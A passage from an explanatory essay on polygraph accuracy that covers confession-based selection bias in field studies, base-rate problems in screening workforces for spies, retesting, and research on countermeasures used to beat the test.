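Suppose an examiner ignores the charts and tosses a coin to decide who fails. The examiner tests 100 guilty suspects, and 50 of them fail. The police interrogate only those 50, and 20 confess. The other 80 cases stay unsolved. A researcher who wants to be sure who was guilty then studies only the cases that ended in a confession. All 20 of these suspects had failed, so the researcher reports that the test caught 20 liars out of 20, even though it caught only 50 of the original 100.

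The same selection can hide mistakes about innocent people. According to Iacono, police who have several suspects tend to test them until one fails. Imagine 100 thefts, each with one innocent and one guilty suspect, where the innocent one is always tested first. The coin fails 50 of the innocent suspects. They have nothing to confess and the police test no one else, so those cases never reach the researcher. In the other 50 cases the thief is tested too, and 25 thieves fail. If 40% of them confess, as before, the researcher gets ten confirmed cases. In each one the thief failed and the innocent suspect passed, so the coin appears to be right about all 20 people.

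Researchers normally have a second examiner score the charts without knowing anything about the case. This doesn't remove the selection bias, because two examiners usually read the same chart the same way. When examiners in one study rescored 267 police charts, their scores agreed with the originals at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the cases were selected in a way that ensured the first examiner's verdict was right, the second examiner will mostly be right too.

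Police do sometimes get confessions from people who passed, so the real bias must be smaller than in the coin example. The National Research Council worked through a milder case in which 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail the test, a true sensitivity of 67%. Police get confessions from 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass, or 60 and 10 people. A study of these 70 people would report a sensitivity of 86%, because 60 of them failed. At the same confession rates, a true sensitivity of 80% would be reported as 92%.

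Confessions can also be false. The Center for Inquiry (2005) describes people who trusted the polygraph so much that, after failing, they doubted their own memories and came to think they must be guilty. Gougler and colleagues also found a false confession in a study of the Integrated Zone Comparison Technique. The researchers removed the person who had confessed, one of six truthful participants, and reported perfect accuracy.

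Honts and colleagues dismiss the coin example as "a pure invention of the mind" built on untenable assumptions. They note that none of the 42 peer-reviewed field studies they examined had as many false positives as correctly identified liars. This reply is weak because the selection would remove false positives from a study whether the test was good or bad.

Two field studies that tested people in pairs provide better evidence of the polygraph's accuracy. When two people contradict each other about an event, one of them is presumably lying, and researchers can in principle estimate accuracy from how often the two results differ, without knowing who lied. If each test is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, one person will pass and the other will fail in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, compared with 50% if the results were random. The two studies had correlations of 0.72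 and 0.80, against an average of 0.71 for field studies, so not relying on confessions did not lower the result. However, the two tests may not be independent. An examiner who has just failed one member of a pair has good reason to expect the other to pass, and if that expectation affects the second test, the results will differ more often than the test's accuracy justifies.

Iacono's evidence is a 1991 study that he and his colleague Patrick carried out with Canada's federal police. They chose cases in which nobody had confessed after the polygraph test, then searched the files for later confessions, often from someone who had never taken it. Blind scoring of the charts correctly classified only 57% of the innocent suspects. The researchers could not produce a figure for guilty suspects, because the police generally stopped investigating once someone had failed. This may also have kept innocent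 people who clearly failed out of the sample, in which case the true figure is below 57%. Honts and colleagues regard studies with such low accuracy as outliers. Files from one police force are not enough to settle the dispute, but Patrick and Iacono did try to remove the flaw that most of the other studies share.

The same argument has now reached machine learning. Asonov, Krylov and colleagues (2023), in *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph*, trained a program on 2,094 recordings from the screening of job applicants and employees, using the examiners' verdicts as the correct answers. A reviewer could then recheck cases where the program disagreed with the examiner. The team judged 30 verdicts to be mistaken and concluded that examiners in the field are wrong at least 1.5% of the time. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024), in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific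 research*, object that nobody knows who lied in any of the 2,094 sessions, so a reviewer who disagrees with an examiner is only offering a second opinion. They are right about what such a program can learn, because if examiners tend to fail nervous honest people, a program trained on their verdicts will learn to do the same, and its creators will count those mistakes as correct answers.

### Do mock crimes make the test look better or worse?

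Laboratory studies avoid the confession problem, but a student who "steals" an envelope for course credit has little to fear. Polygraph examiners have long argued that these studies understate the test's accuracy, because a real thief will react more strongly to the accusation.

The correlations that Honts and colleagues found seem to support the claim that high stakes improve accuracy. They were 0.61 in experiments that offered participants no reason to pass, 0.65 in those that offered some reward, and 0.76 where the consequences were real. However, the last group consists of field studies, nearly all of which relied on confessions, and the difference between the two groups of experiments could be due to chance. The apparent benefit of high stakes could therefore come entirely from how researchers select real cases.

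Critics expect the test to be less accurate for innocent people when the stakes are higher. Iacono argues that an innocent student in a laboratory may well find prying questions about past misdeeds more disturbing than an accusation about a staged theft. In a police station, an innocent suspect could lose a job or their freedom over the accusation. He also notes that laboratory thieves take the test right after their crime, while real suspects may already have denied the accusation so many times that they no longer react much to it, which would help the guilty pass.

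The National Research Council sided with the critics on this point, partly because of experience with medical tests. These seldom do as well in everyday use as in early trials, which tend to use clear-cut cases and expert staff. Laboratory studies of the polygraph have similar advantages, with well-maintained equipment, trained examiners and volunteers who know whether they are lying.

Honts and colleagues reply that the test works in much the same way whether or not anything is at stake, so it can't depend on fear. This is a reasonable argument against the theory that a liar's fear drives the results, but it doesn't show how fear affects an innocent suspect. That is hard to test because researchers can't threaten volunteers with prison. The Council found only one laboratory-style study in which the result affected people's lives outside the experiment, and it was too small to be useful.

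### How much comes from the case file?

If examiners owe part of their accuracy to the case file, they should do worse when they know less about the case. A compendium from the polygraph profession, *The Validity and Reliability of Polygraph Testing* (1997), contains figures that fit this pattern. Accuracy averaged 98% in 12 studies of field examinations, 92% in 11 studies where people other than the original examiner read charts from confirmed cases, and 80% in 41 studies of laboratory simulations. But the three groups of studies also differ in other ways.

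Blind scoring only partly deals with this, because it cannot undo any effect that the first examiner's suspicions had on the suspect's reactions. *Believing Is Seeing* (2018), published in the examiners' own journal, argues that expectations can also bias scorers, even when they use numerical scoring systems, although scorers usually agree with one another when they work blind. In the test's defence, laboratory examiners have no police file to rely on and still do much better than chance.

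The National Research Council suggested an experiment to measure what the charts add. Researchers would secretly replace some of the examinee's readings with those of another person hearing the same questions in a different room. If examiners did just as well with the substituted readings, the charts would be adding nothing. In 2003 the Council found no field experiments of this kind, and essentially no evidence on whether polygraph results improve on what investigators can learn by other means.

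This gap weakens one of Honts and colleagues' main arguments. They compare the polygraph with unaided judges, who are right about 54% of the time, and call it indefensible to make police give up the better method. But detectives also have witnesses, records and physical evidence. A fair comparison would be between an investigation that uses the polygraph and one that spends the same time and money on something else.

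The lack of evidence also weakens Honts's view that good results can make up for the missing theory. He and his colleagues point out that doctors have prescribed aspirin since the late 1800s without a complete explanation of how it works. But a doctor can usually tell whether a patient's fever has gone down, while an examiner often doesn't find out whether the suspect was lying.

### Missing studies and interested parties

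If researchers tend to publish only the studies in which the polygraph does well, averages of the published results will be too high. Honts and colleagues checked for this with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its size. Results from small studies vary widely by chance, so the plot will be lopsided if the disappointing ones were not published. Their plot was symmetrical. However, peer-reviewed studies reported higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.64 for other reports. Honts and colleagues take this as a reason to give peer-reviewed work more weight, but the same difference would appear if good results were easier to publish. A funnel plot also cannot detect a bias that affects all the studies alike, such as the reliance on confessions.

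The National Research Council worried that results might also have been selected deliberately. Agencies that use the polygraph had paid for most American research on it, and the Defense Department institute that sponsored studies also trained examiners. The Council heard reports that researchers had been forbidden to present their findings or removed from their posts, mostly in the early 1990s, but it did not investigate these reports. Two agencies failed to provide unclassified studies it requested. However, when the Council roughly classified studies by funding source, it found little difference in their results.

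Almost everyone who has reviewed this evidence has some stake in it. Honts and Handler are licensed examiners who conduct tests and testify as paid experts. Handler also edits the polygraph association's journal, worked for the lie-detection company Converus, and helped write the 2011 survey, whose committee consisted of the association's officers and members. The survey's introduction describes the wider reforms as a way to "ensure our survival in the years ahead".

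The survey nevertheless excluded two methods with reported accuracy above 99% from its averages, noting that their inventors had run the studies and taken part in them. The replication data for one of these methods, the Matte Quadri-Track Zone Comparison Technique, at first contained only cases the scorers had got right.

The critics have interests as well. Iacono has advised the CIA and the Defense Department on polygraph testing, and Ben-Shakhar has spent much of his career on the rival concealed information test. Researchers on both sides have testified as experts in court. The National Research Council's study received money from the Department of Energy, which was screening its own staff with the polygraph, but the report came out against that programme.

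American courts that follow the *Frye* rule must consider what the wider scientific community thinks. In the 1990s Iacono and Lykken surveyed members of the Society for Psychophysiological Research, who study the links between mind and body, and senior members of the American Psychological Association's general psychology division. Response rates were high, at 91% and 74%. Only about a third of each group thought the comparison question test was scientifically sound, and about a quarter would have allowed it in court. In two earlier surveys of the Society, about 61% agreed that polygraph interpretation was a useful tool when considered with other information, which seems to contradict the later results.

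The survey results probably differ because the questions were different. The earlier surveys did not mention the comparison question test or its use in court, and someone could find a test useful for getting confessions without thinking it valid. Iacono and Lykken were prominent critics of the test, but they described it to respondents using an account by one of its leading supporters. Their results are now about three decades old.

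### What both camps accept

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that the comparison question test makes mistakes but separates liars from truthful people better than chance when it concerns a specific incident. Gougler and colleagues write that the evidence cannot support claims of "perfect or near-perfect accuracy" and concede that relying on confessions may hide errors. Honts and colleagues call the methods of the field studies "disturbingly invariant" and want researchers to try different ones.

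They also agree that a test can be accurate on average in published studies and still perform badly in practice. Honts examined the FBI's procedures after one of its supervisors testified in a 2016 criminal case that the bureau cared a great deal about missing liars and hardly at all about failing innocent people. The FBI treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts calculated that under these rules only 17% of innocent people would avoid an interrogation, and warned that the rest faced a needless risk of falsely confessing.

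The main accuracy figures also do not apply to every use of the polygraph. Honts and colleagues left broad pre-employment tests out of their analysis, and Vrij complains that examiners quote accuracy rates of 80% to 90% from specific-incident tests when defending much vaguer ones. The National Research Council found only one study of a real screening programme, and it was flawed. The council expected screening to be less accurate than testing about a known event, and agencies screen groups in which almost everyone is innocent.

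## What happens when the test is used to find a few spies among thousands?

Most of the people who fail will be loyal, unless the agency makes the test so lenient that most of the spies pass. The National Research Council showed this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought polygraph screening could reach in practice. The results depend on the cut-off the agency chooses:

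| Cut-off | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Middle | 5 | 340 | 5 | 9,650 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

Under the strict cut-off, 1,606 people fail and eight of them are spies, or about one in 200. An examiner cannot tell those eight from the other 1,598 by looking at the charts. Under the lenient cut-off, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access to secrets. The Council, which was examining the screening of staff at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories, called this "an unacceptable choice".

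### Why a failed test means so little

Bayes' rule explains the result, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which here compare the number of spies with the number of loyal employees:

odds after failing = odds before the test × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

Before the test, the odds that any one employee is a spy are 1 to 999. With the strict cut-off, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail, so a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (0.80 ÷ 0.16). Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the initial odds by five gives the odds that an employee who fails is a spy, which are 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200. Failing is evidence against an employee, but spies are so rare that an employee who fails is still almost certainly loyal.

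A pass changes the odds even less. It multiplies them by the share of spies who pass divided by the share of loyal employees who pass, which is 0.20 ÷ 0.84, or 0.24. The chance that the employee is a spy falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200. Under the lenient cut-off, it falls only to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the Council found that security officials widely believed a pass "clears" a person of suspicion. Once new employees passed, some agencies gave them the same access to classified material as everyone else, even though their background investigations were unfinished. Under that rule, a spy who passes could do more damage than if the agency had used no polygraph and waited for the investigation.

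For half the people who fail the test to be spies, a spy would have to be 999 times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (a likelihood ratio of 999). If the test still caught 80% of spies, its false positive rate could be no higher than 0.80 ÷ 999, or about 0.08%. Eight loyal employees would then fail, instead of 1,598. If the scores of spies and loyal employees followed bell curves of equal width, such a test would have an accuracy index of about 0.998, compared with a median of 0.86 in the Council's laboratory datasets.

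At lower accuracy the numbers get worse, but the base rate matters far more. The Council calculated how many truthful people would fail for each liar caught, with the cut-off set to catch 80% of liars:

| Share of liars among those tested | Index of 0.90 | Index of 0.80 | Index of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

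(The 208 differs from the 200 above only because of rounding.) Raising the index from 0.70 to 0.90 cuts the number of false accusations per liar to a third. Testing a group that is half liars, instead of a workforce with one liar in 1,000, cuts it to about a thousandth.

Nobody knows the share of spies in any agency, but one in 1,000 may be too high. The Council counted one major spy caught at the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. If there had really been ten spies, the strict cut-off would fail about 2,000 loyal agents for each spy it caught, even with an index of 0.90.

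### Why the same test can help detectives

Suppose police give the same test, with the same strict cut-off, to a group of suspects, half of them guilty. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, and a failed test raises them to 5 to 1. A pass lowers the chance of guilt from 50% to 19%. One in six of those who fail is innocent, so failing is a poor basis for a conviction, but a detective could reasonably use it to decide whom to investigate next.

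Honts and colleagues measure how far a test result moves the probability of guilt, which they call information gain, and how this changes with the base rate. In a group of studies with typical accuracy, a failed test moved the probability most, by 37 percentage points, when 32% of the people tested were guilty. A pass moved it most, by 48 points, when 78% were guilty. In American state courts, about 66% of defendants plead guilty or lose at trial, and at that base rate a pass is about twice as informative as a failure. Their calculations start at a base rate of 1%. The rate in the Council's example is a tenth of that, and a failed test there moves the probability by only 0.4 of a point. Honts and colleagues also accept that spies are likely to be very rare among the employees whom agencies screen. Their case for using the test on suspects can therefore be right without supporting its use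 on a whole workforce.

Some screening falls between these extremes. The Council's example is the hundreds of people American forces held in Afghanistan in late 2001, a sizable share of whom may have belonged to Al Qaeda. Interrogators could also have used a concealed information test, asking about details that few outsiders knew, such as the layout of training camps. A high base rate and specific questions both make a test more useful, and the weapons laboratories had neither.

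### Right 99.5% of the time

Under the lenient cut-off, the test correctly classifies two of the ten spies and 9,951 loyal employees, or 99.5% of the 10,000 people tested. Declaring everyone loyal without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. Loyal employees make up nearly the whole workforce, so the percentage mostly reflects how many of them pass. It rises from 84% under the strict cut-off to 97% under the middle one and 99.5% under the lenient one, even though the test catches fewer spies.

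Real programmes appear to have used lenient cut-offs. The Defense Department reported in 2001 that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, or 3%, had produced significant reactions or substantive information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the bureau tested about 700 of its staff. Its director said in 2002 that less than 1% of them had results that remained unresolved. The Council worked out what share of spies such programmes could catch, assuming that nearly everyone who failed was loyal:

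| Share of employees who fail | Index of 0.90 | Index of 0.80 | Index of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48% | 25% | 14% |
| 1% | 30% | 13% | 7% |

An agency can catch more spies by making the test stricter, but the number of loyal employees it fails for each additional spy rises. In the 10,000-employee example, moving from the lenient to the middle cut-off catches three more spies and fails another 301 loyal employees, or about 100 per spy. Moving from the middle to the strict cut-off also catches three more spies, but fails another 1,258 loyal employees, or about 420 per spy. Whether a stricter cut-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a spy could do and what happens to the people who fail. Wrongly rejecting an applicant for a job as a baggage screener does less harm than suspending a nuclear physicist whom a laboratory has spent years training. The Council saw no scientific way to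 measure such harms on a single scale and left the choice to elected officials.

Even with an official cut-off, who fails may depend on the examiner, because examiners can apply different standards to the same charts. In a 1981 study that the Council describes, Szucko and Kleinmuntz had six experienced interpreters read charts from 30 people, half of them guilty of a mock crime, and rate their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-category scale. With the cut-off at the same point on that scale, the interpreter most cautious about judging people guilty would have failed 27% of the innocent people, and the least cautious 76%.

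### Using the test as a first filter

Agencies can reply that a failed test only starts an inquiry. The Department of Energy's rules, for example, barred managers from acting against an employee solely because of a polygraph result. On this view, the polygraph is a cheap way to decide whom to investigate, and it does little harm even if most of the people investigated are loyal.

Doctors use cancer screening in a similar way. Most people with a worrying mammogram or prostate blood test do not have cancer, but doctors can follow up with a biopsy, which is more invasive and expensive but more accurate. The Council noted that doctors only occasionally screen groups in which a disease is very rare, and that they then rely on a far more accurate first test or a better follow-up test. The Council knew of no follow-up test for finding spies that was more accurate than the polygraph.

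The remaining option is a detailed investigation. Under the strict cut-off, the agency would have to carry out 1,606 investigations to examine eight spies. With an accuracy index of 0.80, it would need more than 3,600. Many might never be resolved, because a person about whom investigators find nothing could be a loyal employee or a careful spy. The Council cites the Webster Commission, an official review of FBI security, which reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years.

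A filter also limits how many spies the whole process can catch. The two spies who pass the polygraph get no further scrutiny, and the investigators will miss some of the other eight. If they recognise half of those eight, the process catches four of the ten spies, or 40%.

The weapons laboratories' results show how hard it is to judge a screening test when the follow-up is mainly an interview. Among the first 2,000 employees tested, 85 showed significant reactions, and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted minor lapses, such as briefly leaving a secure computer on. Some officials took the admissions as proof that the test was accurate, but the Council heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor violation. Interrogating 85 people who had passed might have produced as many admissions, but nobody had tried it. If the programme was meant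 to find spies and none of the 85 was hiding something worse, all of them were false positives.

The Webster Commission proposed testing only the people who could do the most damage. Testing fewer people would reduce the number of false accusations and the cost of investigating them, but a loyal employee who took the test would be just as likely to fail. If 1,000 people were tested and one was a spy, about 160 loyal employees would still fail under the strict cut-off.

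### Testing people again

In theory, repeating the test could clear most of the loyal employees who fail it. Suppose an agency retests everyone who fails under the strict cut-off and investigates only those who fail again. If the two results are independent, meaning that a loyal employee's chance of failing the second test does not depend on the first result, the false positive rate drops to 0.16 × 0.16, or 2.6%, and sensitivity drops to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. About six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both tests. After a third test, about five spies and 41 loyal employees would remain, which is much better than the two spies and 39 loyal employees who fail under the lenient cut-off.

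But errors on the same person are unlikely to be independent. A loyal scientist who reacts strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" because she dreads a false accusation will probably dread it at least as much the second time, when she knows she has already failed. The second examiner may also know the first result and expect her to fail. If the same people fail every time, retesting doesn't clear anyone. If half of the loyal employees who failed once fail again, 799 of them remain, and even if all eight spies also fail again, only about one in 100 of those left is a spy.

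How much repeating the test helps therefore depends on how often truthful people who fail once fail again. The Council found little research on whether a person who takes the comparison question test twice gets the same result. At least one agency followed a failed test with a different type of polygraph test. That could help if the two types made different mistakes, but both record physical reactions, so fear could make a truthful person fail both.

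An agency can instead investigate anyone who fails either of two tests. If the tests' errors were independent, this would catch between nine and ten of the ten spies but also fail about 2,940 loyal employees. Regularly retesting a whole workforce has the same effect, since each new test gives both spies and loyal employees another chance to fail. The Council considered what would have happened if Hanssen had taken three tests during 15 years of spying, under a programme as lenient as the FBI's later one. If each test failed 1% of employees and the results were independent, his chance of failing at least one would have been about 66% with an accuracy index of 0.90, 34% with an index of 0.80 and 20% with 0.70. About 3% of loyal employees would also have failed at least once, so he would have been one of many people who failed, if he had failed at all.

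### Combining the test with other evidence

Other evidence can solve the base rate problem if it narrows the search first. Suppose investigators use travel, financial and computer records to reduce the 10,000 employees to 100, and all ten spies are among them. The strict cut-off then fails eight spies and about 14 loyal employees, a manageable list. But most of the improvement comes from the records, which raise the odds that a remaining employee is a spy from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. Failing the polygraph raises those odds by a further factor of five.

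The polygraph adds even that much only if its errors are independent of the other evidence. As the Council explains, any overlap between two tests reduces the new information the second provides. If an employee's file has influenced the examiner's verdict, a security officer who treats the file and the failed test as separate reasons for suspicion counts the same evidence twice.

Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a test adds to the other evidence. The Council found no study that tried to measure this directly for the polygraph, and no serious research on combining the polygraph with other tests in a sequence. It also found no written standards at any agency for weighing a polygraph result against other information. It repeatedly asked the Department of Energy for the manual that was supposed to contain such rules. Officials first said the manual was restricted and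 later that they were still writing it.

Security officials in several agencies told the Council that the polygraph revealed far more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. They may be right, but such conduct often comes to light because people admit it. Between 1994 and 2001 the FBI gave about 27,000 polygraph tests to job applicants and judged more than 5,800 of them deceptive. According to the Council, almost 4,000 of those cases involved an admission of something disqualifying or something the applicant had previously left out. Fewer than 1,800 could have been based on the charts alone, and some of those applicants may have failed because examiners suspected them of trying to manipulate the test. An applicant who confesses because he believes in the machine gives the agency useful information, but his confession doesn't show whether the machine can identify a spy who keeps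 quiet. The calculations for the 10,000 employees also assume that none of the ten spies has learned how to beat the test.

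## Can people learn to beat the test?

Some people can, at least in a laboratory. In a series of American experiments, about half of the guilty volunteers who received brief personal coaching beat the test. Volunteers who tried without a coach gained nothing, and the innocent ones may have made themselves less likely to pass. The National Research Council found no research on people with strong motives and extensive training, such as spies.

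The comparison question test is vulnerable to countermeasures because its result depends on the difference between two reactions. The bookkeeper's total of −11 would rise if the bookkeeper reacted less to the cash-box questions or more to the comparison questions, and the bookkeeper has some influence over both. According to the National Research Council, conscious effort can alter every reaction the polygraph records. On the chart, a deliberate reaction may look like one that a question provoked.

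Countermeasures can be physical (deliberate bodily acts), mental (deliberate thoughts) or pharmacological (drugs). Drugs look unpromising in theory, because a sedative should weaken the reactions to both kinds of question and make the chart inconclusive. The few experiments used the concealed information test. In 1981 a tranquilliser helped students hide what they knew, but the same dose had no effect when Iacono and colleagues tested it in 1992.

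### Half an hour of coaching

Charles Honts and Robert Hodes ran two of the earliest coaching experiments. The first, described in *The Detection of Physical Countermeasures* (1983), involved 48 psychology students, 36 of whom stole a copy of an exam. An assistant explained the theory of the polygraph test to 24 of the thieves and spent up to 15 minutes coaching each in a single physical countermeasure. About a week later, an experienced examiner tested all 48 students, who would earn double course credit if they passed. The coaching made no significant difference to the verdicts. But 42% of the tests were inconclusive, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

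The second experiment had 57 students, including 19 coached thieves and 19 uncoached ones. This time the coaching lasted up to 30 minutes, covered two physical countermeasures used together, and included a practice test. None of the uncoached thieves passed. The coached thieves did much better, and the examiner, who was watching for countermeasures, often missed them:

| Verdict on coached thieves | Number | Countermeasures noticed during the test |
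|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 5 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 7 | 3 |
| Deceptive | 7 | 6 |

Honts and Hodes report that of the 12 coached thieves who got a definite verdict, five (42%) passed. Of all 19 coached thieves, 26% passed and only 37% failed. With so few people, the true pass rate among those who get a definite verdict could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

Honts published further experiments with David Raskin and John Kircher in 1987 and 1994. They designed the coaching to imitate a hostile intelligence service preparing someone to infiltrate the American government. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (Honts, Amato and Gordon, 2001) reports that in these experiments physical and mental countermeasures each worked, and about half of the coached participants beat the test.

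Honts defended the polygraph, so he had no obvious reason to want this result. But the National Research Council noted that most of the evidence came from him and his colleagues, and it wanted other laboratories to confirm the result. The experiments also used mock crimes with small rewards. A real suspect has more reason to practise but also more to fear, and usually faces a more experienced interrogator, so countermeasures could work better or worse outside the laboratory.

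### Trying without a coach

Many guilty volunteers try to beat the test without any coaching. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, looked at 65 people from four mock-crime experiments. Sixty percent of the guilty participants said they had tried to beat the test, most often by relaxing or controlling their breathing. These attempts had no detectable effect on their results.

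The 2001 study found the same with more people. Honts, Amato and Gordon recruited 192 adults through newspaper advertisements and had half of them steal an envelope containing a dollar. Afterwards, 90% of the thieves admitted to using at least one countermeasure, but those who had used them scored no better than those who had not.

Reading about the test does not seem to help much either. In *The Effects of Information and Practice on the Accuracy of Physiological Detection*, Rovner (1979) tested 72 people, half of them mock thieves, and offered each a $10 bonus for passing. The test correctly classified 95% of those given no information, and the same share of those given a detailed explanation of the test and advice on appearing innocent. Accuracy fell to 71% in a third group that also took two practice tests, but this was because the test misjudged more innocent people, not because it caught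 fewer thieves.

In *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test* (Honts and Alloway, 2007), some participants kept a book about the test, including possible countermeasures, for a week. They then took a version of the test designed to screen for espionage and sabotage. The study found that the book did not affect the test's validity, but each group had only ten people. If the book helped one guilty reader in five to pass, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that it helped nobody in a group of ten.

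A coach, unlike a book, can watch a person practise and correct mistakes. If that explains the difference, countermeasures are a smaller problem for police than for security agencies, because most burglars don't have a coach, while a foreign intelligence service can provide one for its agents.

### When innocent people try to help themselves

An innocent person who knows that the polygraph makes mistakes has a good reason to try to influence the result. In the 1988 study, none of the innocent participants reported doing so, but by 2001, 46% did. Those who tried averaged −3.9, compared with +4.6 for those who didn't. Both averages would be inconclusive under the cut-offs of −6 and +6 used for the bookkeeper, but the people who tried to look innocent were much closer to failing.

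Honts, Amato and Gordon conclude that countermeasures hurt innocent people, but their participants decided for themselves whether to try any. Those who were more frightened by the accusation may have been more likely both to try countermeasures and to score badly, so fear alone could explain their lower scores. Rovner's experiment is better evidence of harm because he decided who would receive information and practice. Even there, the harm may have come from familiarity with the test. The test depends on innocent people being troubled by the comparison questions, and those who know what the questions are for may no longer be.

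Innocent people can also get into trouble because examiners often treat countermeasures as proof of guilt. In a 1999 Ohio case, a police sergeant testified that a man had controlled his breathing, "which is only done for one reason, and that's to cover deception." Several federal agencies told the National Research Council that they might treat employees who appeared to use countermeasures as if they had failed the test. Other programmes are more cautious. *A Field Assessment of Automated Presentations of Polygraph Test* (Krapohl, Dutton and Pruett, 2022) describes a large offender-management programme in which examiners who suspect countermeasures can record "no opinion".

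In a security agency, even a perfect detector of countermeasures would mostly flag loyal people. Suppose all ten spies in the workforce of 10,000 use countermeasures, and so does one loyal employee in 20. The detector would flag about 500 loyal employees along with the ten spies. If loyal employees used countermeasures as often as the innocent volunteers did in 2001, it would flag about 4,600 of them.

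### Can examiners spot it?

Examiners have long said that they can spot attempts to beat the test. A 1977 handbook calls any attempt to distort a test "readily apparent" to an experienced examiner. One examiner reviewed 100 of his own cases in which he had judged the person deceptive, and reported that 90% of those tested about a specific issue had tried to distort the result. But an examiner cannot tell from his own files how many people used countermeasures without being noticed. In the second Virginia experiment, the examiner noticed six of the seven coached thieves whose countermeasures failed, but only one of the five whose countermeasures worked. An examiner with this record would remember catching many failed attempts and would have little idea how many successful ones he had missed.

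Honts and Hodes conclude that examiners could not detect countermeasures better than chance. Their first experiment supports this conclusion, but their second gives some reason to doubt it. In the first, after studying the charts, the examiner suspected countermeasures in nine of the 24 coached thieves and seven of the 24 uncoached people. In the second, he suspected ten of the 19 coached thieves and seven of the other 38 people. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 100, so the charts may have contained some useful signs. He still missed nearly half of the coached thieves, even though he knew which countermeasures to look for and how many people would use them.

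In the 2001 study, three instructors from the Defense Department's polygraph school examined the charts and rated how likely each person was to have used countermeasures. Their ratings had no relationship to what people reported doing (an average correlation of −0.01), and the instructors barely agreed with one another (0.27). They judged 44 times that someone had used countermeasures, and 21 of those judgments were about innocent people. They had only the charts to go on, though, and most of the attempts they missed had not helped the guilty.

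The National Research Council mentions some evidence that motion sensors can detect specific kinds of movement, which may help examiners catch physical countermeasures, but it found no evidence that examiners can detect mental ones. Examiners can also try to make the pattern of questions harder for suspects to work out. In a two-issue format that Barland (1983) proposed, a question about drugs interrupts the regular alternation of comparison and relevant questions, partly to confuse a guilty suspect who is looking for the pattern. Barland acknowledged that nobody had validated the format.

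The Council concluded that people may be able to learn effective countermeasures, and that research had not established whether examiners could catch them by looking systematically. It asked federal agencies for any classified research on the subject, but neither their replies nor a classified briefing revealed any. It suggested that researchers look for patterns that particular countermeasures might leave in the body, then test whether examiners can recognise them. It found no sign that anyone had tried this.

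### Recognition tests are harder to beat, but not immune

The concealed information test at first seemed resistant to countermeasures. In 1960 Lykken gave volunteers a 15-minute lecture on the test and possible countermeasures, and offered $10 to anyone who could defeat it. The test still classified everyone correctly. But when Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996) coached some of their 40 participants, physical countermeasures reduced the test's accuracy, and mental ones reduced it less. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* concludes that the test has "no special immunity".

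Countermeasures affect some measurements more than others. Ben-Shakhar describes two experiments in which mental countermeasures made the skin response less useful but had no visible effect on the breathing measure. Japanese police examiners record several kinds of measurement, which gives them some protection. According to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (2012), they also watch for frequent movements, sighs and sniffs, and tell the suspect to stop.

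Elaad and Zvi (2019), in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, review several such experiments and note that guilty people who used countermeasures still reacted more strongly to the true details than uninformed innocent people did. In one of them, countermeasures disrupted eye measurements more than skin, heart or breathing measurements, so the eye-tracking camera in Krakow might do worse against coached suspects. In *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* (2023), participants who practised with individual feedback got better at beating an eye-movement test, but a statistical program could still detect that they recognised the faces. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures*, found that mental countermeasures weakened one brain-wave sign of recognition but not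 another.

Recognition tests have another advantage, because a suspect has to know which item is true to strengthen only the reactions to the false ones. If an examiner could reliably detect that a suspect had treated the true item differently, the countermeasure itself would be evidence of guilty knowledge.

### Why a trained spy changes the calculation

Accuracy studies of the polygraph mostly test people who have never prepared for it. The results may be a fair guide to the test's accuracy on ordinary employees, but they are a weaker guide for spies, who have far more reason to prepare and may have professional help. Medical screening doesn't have this problem, because patients can't train themselves to hide a tumour from a scan.

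The effect on a screening programme could be large and still go unnoticed. In the earlier example, eight spies fail under the strict cut-off. If training lets four of them pass, the number of loyal employees who fail for each spy caught doubles from about 200 to about 400. The agency would see 1,602 failures instead of 1,606, and a validation study using untrained volunteers would measure the same accuracy as before.

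Screening might also be harder for spies to beat than a test about a theft, because they may have trouble telling vague accusing questions from comparison questions. But the same vagueness makes the test less accurate.

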